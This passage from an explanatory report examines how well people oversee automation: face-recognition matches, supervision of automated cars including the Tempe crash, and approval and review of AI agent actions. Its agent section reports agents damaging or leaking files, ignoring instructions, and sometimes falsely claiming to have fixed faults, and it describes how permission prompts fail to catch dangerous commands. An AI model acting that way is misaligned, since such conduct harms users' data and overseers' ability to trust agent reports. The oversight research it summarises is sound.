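| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have caught no fraud but would still have scored 50%, slightly better than the officers, who checked about 60 such lists a day. The examiners did better because they chose fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, they were as likely as everyone else to say that the applicant was not there.

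One reason for the low scores is that faces change with age. Adults' earlier photographs were nearly ten years old on average, and in a first experiment, students did even worse with children, whose faces change quickly. But aging cannot explain the errors people made on lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the way the software chooses faces. In older experiments, researchers picked the non-matching faces by eye from small collections, and people made errors about 30% of the time. Software that searches a million faces will find strangers who look far more like the applicant.

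The length of the list adds to the difficulty. The Sydney officers accepted 14% of impostors. If a reviewer accepted wrong faces at the same rate and judged the eight faces independently, they would reject all eight about 30% of the time (0.86⁸) and wrongly pick someone from the other 70% of lists. A larger database makes this worse, because the eighth-best match among a million people is likely to be a closer lookalike than the best match among a hundred.

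This division of work is awkward because the software removes the faces that a person could reject at a glance and leaves those that a person is most likely to confuse. However, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) notes that some of the software's errors are obvious to people, and a reviewer can protect against these.

Information shown with a list of candidates can also influence the reviewer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three candidates. The researchers assigned similarity scores at random, and participants thought the candidates with high scores looked more like the criminal. In a second task, they favoured whichever candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes. All the candidates were presumably innocent, but 74%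 of participants picked one in the first task and 57% did in the second.

### Short nights and long sessions

The Berlin students who supervised a life-support system after a night awake knew they were tired and checked more carefully. People who compare faces may not make up for poor sleep this way. In *Perceptual impairment in face identification with poor sleep*, Beattie, Walsh and colleagues (2016) gave a standard face-matching test to 25 people who had averaged about 5 hours of sleep a night over three nights and 25 who had averaged 8. The short sleepers made more errors but took no longer to answer and were no less confident.

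In another experiment, visitors to a science centre who had symptoms of insomnia also did slightly worse than normal sleepers, and were more confident than them when wrong. Those with insomnia mainly mistook different people for the same person, while the short sleepers mainly failed to recognise that two faces belonged to the same person. Beattie and colleagues did not control how much anyone slept, so anxiety or low mood might explain some of the difference.

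The evidence on long sessions is more consistent. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016), participants became more inclined to answer "same person" as the experiment went on. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) found the same tendency when different-person pairs were rare, as impostors are at a border. Accuracy also fell in both studies when people had to hurry, though the time limit at which it fell ranged from two to eight seconds per pair.

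As people checking faces become more inclined to answer "same person", they let more impostors through, much as baggage screeners let more weapons through when they become more reluctant to flag bags. Breaks may not prevent this. Hua and her colleagues cite a 2015 study by Hamood Alenezi and others, which found that neither enforced rests nor moving to another desk kept accuracy from falling during a long face-matching task.

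### The two-person rule

In response to these errors, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act says an organisation may not act on certain biometric identifications until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" them (European Commission, *Article 14*).

The rule covers remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. Searching a police database for a face from a street camera is an example. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that the Act excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so the rule does not require a second person for a passport gate.

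Under an exception to the rule, EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match can most easily lead to detention.

The rule will not apply to biometric systems until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Some systems already on the market may qualify for a further grace period.

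### When two people make the same mistake

If two people would each accept 14% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would accept only about 2%. Under the nuclear handbook's formula for high dependence, both would accept 8%. Requiring both to agree would also mean rejecting more true matches. If each person wrongly rejects 6%, the two-person check would reject almost 12%.

People's errors can be correlated even when they work separately. Suppose that 80 of every 100 false matches look fairly different and fool 5% of people, while the other 20 are close lookalikes and fool half. Each person would accept 14 of the 100 on average. Two people would both accept about 5, rather than the 2 expected if their errors were independent, because the same lookalikes fool them both. If a database search produces only close lookalikes, both would accept 25 of every 100.

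Real faces seem to behave like this to some extent. Towler and colleagues found that examiners and super-recognisers tended to agree about which pairs of different people looked alike (average correlation 0.37), while people and software tended to disagree (−0.19). Those figures come from only seven such pairs, so they are very uncertain.

Pooling judgements still helps. In the same test, forensic laboratories that submitted a group answer scored 97%, compared with 91% for individual examiners. When Towler and colleagues averaged separate ratings, combinations of people and software almost always did better than combinations of people alone, but the software had rated the pairs independently. A program that has just proposed a match cannot also serve as an independent check on it, so the researchers suggest using a different program.

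An organisation can make the two checks more independent. The second person should not know the first person's answer, and neither should see the similarity score or the suspect's record before judging the faces. Better still, the second person could compare a different photograph of the suspect, since two people who look alike in one picture may look less alike in another. The Act requires separate verification but specifies none of these precautions. Its explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, and the operator will usually have seen the software's answer first.

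### An arrest in Detroit

In October 2018 someone stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan's state police searched a database with a still from the shop's security video, and the search produced an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Detroit police put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had seen the theft only on video. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. He was innocent, and prosecutors dropped the case.

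The witness who officially confirmed the computer's match was a contractor who had repeated the software's comparison, using the same video and photograph. The line-up also made the error more likely, because the software had selected Williams from a huge database for his resemblance to the thief. The police arrested him 15 months after the theft, which gave them ample time to find out where he had been that day, so a deadline does not explain the mistake.

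Checking a match with a real eyewitness may not be enough either. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a robbery and carjacking she had not committed. Hua and her colleagues cite her case as an example of an error with life-changing consequences. The victim had met the people involved, so he had his own memory to rely on when he picked Woodruff's photograph from a line-up. But the police had found that photograph by searching for faces like that of a woman in a security video, and a witness can mistake a lookalike for the person he remembers.

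Williams sued, and Detroit agreed to new rules in a settlement in June 2024. Its police may not arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put someone found through a facial recognition search into a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. Officers must also receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years.

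These rules apply only to Detroit's police, but they deal with dependence more directly than the European rule. Under the European rule, two people who find the same resemblance convincing can confirm a match. A Detroit detective also needs another kind of evidence, such as a phone record or a fingerprint, which can be wrong too, but not because two faces look alike.

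## Automated cars: watching the road and taking over

A driver supervising an automated car may have only a few seconds to act, while a detective who doubts a face match can wait for a phone record. The driver has to watch an ordinary road, perhaps for months, and spot the rare moment when the car is about to make a mistake.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation by level. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any time. A Level 3 car lets the driver do something else until it issues a takeover request, an alert to resume control. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a certain area or set of conditions. A company testing a Level 4 car often has an employee sit behind the wheel and do much the same job as a Level 2 driver.

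### Where the seconds go

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into stages. The driver perceives a hazard or an alert, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet into position, and then steers or brakes. The car then needs time to respond.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary van that its software has not detected. With invented but plausible times for the driver, and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the sequence is:

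| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the van | 1 s | 28 m |
| Deciding that the car will not stop by itself | 1 s | 28 m |
| Moving a foot to the brake and pressing it | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| Car braking to a halt | 4 s | 55 m |
| Total | 6.5 s | 125 m |

A driver needs another 56 metres to stop after looking elsewhere for the first two seconds, or after seeing the van at once but waiting two seconds to find out whether the car will brake. Steering around the van may take less room than stopping, but the next lane has to be free.

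### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor records and a camera that filmed the operator. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

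| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
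| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second delay | Looking down |
| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

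Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't there. The company relied on the operator to deal with real hazards, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it was too late for braking to do so.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the scene and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when a British test centre re-created the crash on a closed course, a standard car also either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

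An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The car was leaving a curve when its sensors first detected Herzberg, and drivers on a curve rarely look outside their own lane. The NTSB therefore also calculated how much time the operator had from the start of the straight, which was 3.9 seconds before impact. It estimates that the operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point.

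That estimate is cautious because it subtracts the whole 2.1 seconds the car would have taken to stop, and a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at a steady speed. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, full braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact might just have been enough, which would have given the operator about 2.7 seconds to see Herzberg and react.

### How Uber supervised the operator

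The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting out, and company records show that her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet computer just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction.

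The NTSB found no sign of fatigue and describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, so she may well have learned that looking away usually did no harm. But one night's recording cannot show whether her attention had declined over those trips or had been poor from the start.

Uber banned phones, required operators to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and filmed them, so it could have found this out. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It didn't count the recordings it checked, so those 18 could have been nearly all the offenders or a small fraction of them.

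Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. That person had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

A second operator busy with a laptop might also have missed Herzberg, but would almost certainly have noticed a television show playing on a phone. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

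### Watching the road and still crashing

Cameras like these can make people look at the road, but people must also act on what is there. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether 106 Volvo employees who did not develop automated driving would do so. Each supervised a car that followed another around a test track at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the leading car swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

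In the first experiment, 30 participants received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody crashed, because the car had automatic brakes, but only one participant steered before the car braked.

The other 76 participants had to avoid the obstacle themselves. All of them received a reminder if they looked away for too long, for example after a single 3.4-second glance away. Some also received a reminder if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds. Sixteen received written instructions, and 60 received training that explicitly warned them the car would not detect objects on the road.

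| Reminder | Instruction | Participants | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Written | 16 | 5 |
| Eyes | Training | 30 | 7 |
| Eyes and hands | Training | 30 | 9 |

Of the 76 participants, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle, with no significant differences between the groups. The reminders did improve where people looked, but all five participants who crashed in the first of these groups had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. Most people who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. Those who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle.

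In the Berlin experiments, people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had often failed to take in the readings they opened. Many of the Volvo drivers, by contrast, evidently saw the obstacle but expected the car to act. A clearer view would not have helped them, and by the time they could tell from the car's behaviour that it would not act, it was too late to brake.

Misplaced trust may not explain all the crashes, however. Participants rated their trust after the event, when someone who had just hit a rubbish bag might look for an explanation. Looking away also mattered. In the two groups with training, 38% of those who crashed glanced away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others.

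The test was also hard. Assuming the same braking as in the earlier example, a driver at 70 km/h had to start braking within about 1.6 seconds of the leading car's swerve. The obstacle had been visible on a curve 14 seconds before impact, but the leading car then hid it again. No group drove the car manually, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have hit the obstacle anyway. Some people also did not take the test seriously. Two of the five who crashed in the group with written instructions said they had chosen not to intervene.

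That group had also seen the car mistakenly drift into the next lane 15 minutes earlier, and six of the 16 did nothing about it. Seeing the drift did not prevent later crashes. Similarly, the Berlin students who had seen their aid miss a fault were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis.

Victor and colleagues recommend building cars that either do not rely on the driver or keep the driver sharing control throughout. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, gives some support to the second option. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when supervising the automation than when driving manually.

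### How long takeovers take

Takeover time is the time from a takeover request or a critical event on the road until the driver intervenes. It is 2.5 seconds in the example of the stationary van. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which Eriksson and Stanton found a mean of 2.96 seconds across 25 studies, with individual results from 1.14 to 15 seconds.

Much of this variation depends on the time budget, the time the driver has before the car reaches its limit, for example by hitting something. The table shows the mean takeover times in that review for the four most common budgets. The last column is calculated, and shows how far a car at 100 km/h would still be from the obstacle when the driver intervened.

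| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 52 m |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 54 m |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 92 m |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 110 m |

The car in the example needs 55 metres to stop. With three seconds, an average driver responds very quickly but still hits the van at about 25 km/h. Drivers with more time take longer to respond but have more room left when they do. An earlier review found that they also take over better. In one experiment, people given a 60-second countdown waited almost 20 seconds on average.

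Zhang and colleagues compared 129 studies and found that drivers took over later when they were holding a device or doing another task that required looking at something. They took over sooner if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers on the road may go months without a takeover, so experiments that repeat them probably underestimate how long drivers would take to respond. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, where a slow response can't injure anyone.

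Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that these averages can hide much slower drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose takeover times have a median of 2.5 seconds and the same lognormal spread as the 40-second check in the first section. With a seven-second budget at 100 km/h, a driver must start braking within five seconds. About 8% of drivers would miss that deadline, even though it is twice the median.

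A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by grabbing the wheel and swerving into another car. Studies link fatigue more clearly to poor control of the car after a takeover than to a slow takeover. In the first Volvo experiment, after the car had stopped, the participant who had fallen asleep was asked to press the brake but pressed the accelerator instead.

### Announced takeovers and silent failures

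The Tempe operator took over twice that night. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert that it was about to stop driving itself. She took control in three seconds, which is close to the average in the studies. The second time, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, so she had to notice the failure on her own.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 cars. Takeover alerts were associated with takeover times 64.7% shorter. Taken literally, this means a driver who needs three seconds to take over after an alert would need about eight and a half without one. The true difference may be larger, because a driver who never notices a failure has no takeover time to include in the average. Displaying information on the windscreen was associated with a much smaller reduction of 14.8%.

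A car can announce a takeover only if its software detects that something is wrong, so results from announced takeovers are weak evidence of whether a Level 2 driver will catch a silent failure. In the Tempe crash, the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for a useful alert, but did not calculate that she was in danger until more than four seconds later.

### Robotaxis and remote assistance

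Robotaxi companies have since put the people who monitor the cars in different places. When Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. The monitor could watch the road as well as a driver could, but had no steering wheel or pedals. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides there without a monitor in the car.

Waymo's robotaxis have no human monitor on board. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the car's camera images and answers while the software continues to control the car. The worker's task is closer to checking a display than to supervising a Level 2 car, because the worker receives a prompt and the car can usually wait.

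However, a car that waits for a human reply can hold up traffic. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the replies fell behind. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. A staffing level that suits an ordinary evening may be far too low when every car meets the same problem at once.

Remote assistance also depends on the software to send a request for help. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency too late for a remote worker to study the pictures and reply.

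### Cameras that watch the driver

Manufacturers increasingly use cameras in privately owned cars to check that the driver is watching the road. Since July 2026, all new cars sold in the European Union have needed a system that warns distracted drivers. At 50 km/h or more, the system must respond when the driver looks away, typically downwards, for about 3.5 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in that time.

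Such a warning could still have helped in Tempe, where it would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer roughly a second after she looked up. If she had braked fully about a second after the warning, the car might have stopped in time.

In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers described the system beeping at them and then switching itself off when they did not pay attention. Switching off gives drivers a reason to watch the road next time, but it also returns control to someone who was not watching. Slowing the car down first would give that driver more time to take over.

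In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and concluded that the system's controls had not kept drivers sufficiently engaged. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers had braked or steered late or not at all.

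Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. After more crashes in cars with the new software, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. In October 2025 it also began investigating reports that Teslas using the more advanced Full Self-Driving system had run red lights or entered the wrong lane while a driver was supposed to be supervising.

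### Crashes, miles and missed hazards

None of these findings gives a human error probability for drivers who supervise automation. NHTSA studied crashes, so it could not count the times when a driver noticed a similar hazard and avoided it. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated cars to NHTSA, but those reports do not include the miles driven without a crash.

A death rate can mislead even when the mileage is known. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is a far higher rate than that of ordinary American driving, a little over one death per 100 million miles. But a rate based on a single death is extremely uncertain, and choosing the route because someone died there inflates the rate.

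California has collected annual reports from companies testing automated cars. The reports list miles driven and disengagements, which are the times when the safety driver or the software ended automated driving. A driver who takes over may have prevented a crash or intervened needlessly. The reports do not include hazards the driver missed, so a low number of disengagements could mean that the car drives well or that the driver is not watching.

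Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, including 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, and reports far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That comparison includes the effect of any help from remote workers, but does not show how often their answers were right. It also doesn't cover Level 2 drivers, who use different software on different roads. Road type also limits what Tesla's figures for miles per crash with Autopilot show, because people use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile.

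Airports can insert a known number of false weapons into X-ray images, but researchers cannot safely put obstacles in front of cars on a public road. The nearest substitute is a test track, where they know exactly how many hazards each driver faced. However, the drivers also know they are in an experiment and that a safety driver is in the car.

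## AI agents: approving actions and reviewing finished work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal that a person has set. A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent then searches the project's files, edits some, runs commands and tests the result. Other agents use a web browser to compare prices or fill a shopping basket. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a single request, often in files that the person never opens.

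### What the person sees

People can check an agent before it acts, while it works, or when it has finished.

| Check | What the person sees | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A command, a file name or a short description, with a choice to allow or refuse | What the action will change, whether the task calls for it, and how to undo it |
| Following the record of steps | A list of the agent's actions and stated reasons, often with screenshots | Whether each step happened as described, and what the agent overlooked |
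| Reviewing the result | An answer, a document or a change to some code | What a correct result would be, including in cases that nobody has tried |

Most of an agent's work has no reference mark like the green band on a boiler gauge. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants asked a browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation. Others changed their goals after seeing some of the results. A reviewer in that position has to decide what counts as correct before checking the agent's work.

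### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every command and file change. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for many customers. Users were approving 97% of prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

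If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect checker will approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. To measure how often people miss dangerous requests, researchers have to show them some, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

In a test run by Anthropic, the developer blog Hyrax reports, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Hightower (2026) gives the same overall percentages.

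The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, a weakening response to a prompt or task after many repetitions. Time on task could also explain it, as could a reasonable guess that the next command would be as harmless as most of the earlier ones. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own product. In addition, a catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

Habituation cannot be the main problem, however, because the testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session. A likely reason is that a prompt shows the command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to build a program. If the project includes a software package that an attacker has tampered with, the build can expose a private key, but the prompt looks the same as usual. The lamp at Three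 Mile Island had a similar defect, because it showed the signal sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or being open to such misuse, between February 2024 and March 2026. They identified the model as a cause in 168 reports, for example because it chose the wrong action or ignored an instruction. In 218 reports, they found failures in the surrounding software, which runs the agent's commands and asks for approval. Many reports had more than one cause.

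Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved a loss that the user could not fully reverse. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was known. The true share is probably lower, because people cannot report damage they never discover. Like records of car crashes, these reports do not provide a human error probability.

### What developers admit to

Developers' own accounts suggest that many permission prompts get little attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about these prompts. Respondents could choose several answers, and about 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

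About 77% of them looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to divide limited attention, provided they can tell from the prompt which requests are risky.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was nearly as high among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%). Careful code review cannot make up for approving actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

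Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents.

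Several people said they checked agents less carefully when they were in a hurry. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had three hours to deliver some work and decided, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Because the question combined these three causes, we can't tell how much each one matters. Neither the interviews nor the survey measured errors, and people may not know how carefully they check.

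### Rules written in advance

Standing rules could spare people some of these prompts. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, including email, calendar and travel tasks. The day's goals required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

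One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model had already allowed eight actions, and participants decided the remaining ten. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Measure | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
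|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already working. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically under an "allow" rule.

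The 67% partly reflects who was answering. Someone determined to keep an assistant out of their bank account could choose "never" and would see no prompt about it, so the people who did answer were more permissive. But the blocking rate of 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules stopped, and it was still the lowest. Writing rules may have made participants feel they had already set their limits. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment cannot test that explanation. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable.

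The result for automatic review reflects the participants' decisions more than the model's. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, so a person approved any that went ahead. This group saw fewer prompts than people who approved everything by hand, and a larger share concerned unrequested actions (seven of ten, compared with seven of 18), but this did not lead them to refuse more.

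An unrequested action can be harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rates would be 32% for people who decided everything by hand, 40% for those with automatic review and 61% for those with their own rules, so the three groups would rank in the same order.

Even with the airport call included, Yan's participants blocked a far larger share of doubtful actions than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved, whereas a developer often has to interpret a line of code. The contrast suggests that people judge an action better when they read its consequences than when they read the command, but the two tests differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

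### Following the record of steps

A record of an agent's steps should let people find an error without redoing the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of the record kept by Magentic-UI, a program for supervising a browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, the person and the agent together got the aquarium question wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

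The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flow chart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They took longest with the list. Participants used each display on different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flow chart makes this mistake more likely, because it shows that the agent looked up a price but not whether it was the right one.

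For the last study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each one to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used the old display for four answers and the new one for the other four, with a suggested limit of five minutes per answer.

| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements correct | 73% | 77% |
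| Average time when finding an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole improvement came from the correct answers, of which they rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. The time saving is also uncertain, because it is based on 13 errors found with each display.

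Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green ticks contributed to the false confidence. The new display ticked each requirement that the agent had recorded as complete, even if the agent's record was wrong, yet the ticks looked like reference marks. An explanation from the system under review is therefore a highly dependent check, because a mistake in the work is likely to reappear in the explanation.

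The file-damage reports show that such accounts can be misleading. In 68% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as reporting that it had fixed faults that were still there.

A record of the agent's actions also leaves out what it did not do. Participants wanted to know which websites the agent had ignored and whether a missing price was really unavailable. They were free to look for themselves, and many did the task again. Repeating the task gives an independent answer but removes most of the reason for using an agent.

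### Reviewing finished code

Code is easier to check than a price comparison because a reviewer can run it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some knowingly skipped checks when they were busy or the work seemed unimportant, and others realised only later that they had accepted something without examining it.

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, wrong on two others where it failed the automatic tests, and wrong on the last two but passed the tests. The researchers warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

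Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the fault. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers recorded how far each participant got towards a check of this kind, and their counts account for the 43 misses as follows:

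| What went wrong | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| No check aimed at a risk specific to the task | 29 |
| Checked a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

In 65 of the 71 misses, the participant did more than run the required tests, but the extra checking often consisted of repeating an example or asking the agent to check its own code. The five pieces of evidence that participants overlooked resemble the readings that some of the Berlin students opened but did not take in.

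Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find faults, but they also needed time to correct them. Asking everyone to spend five more minutes would not give them guidance on what to test.

Feedback seems more promising. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but more of those checks addressed the right risk. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

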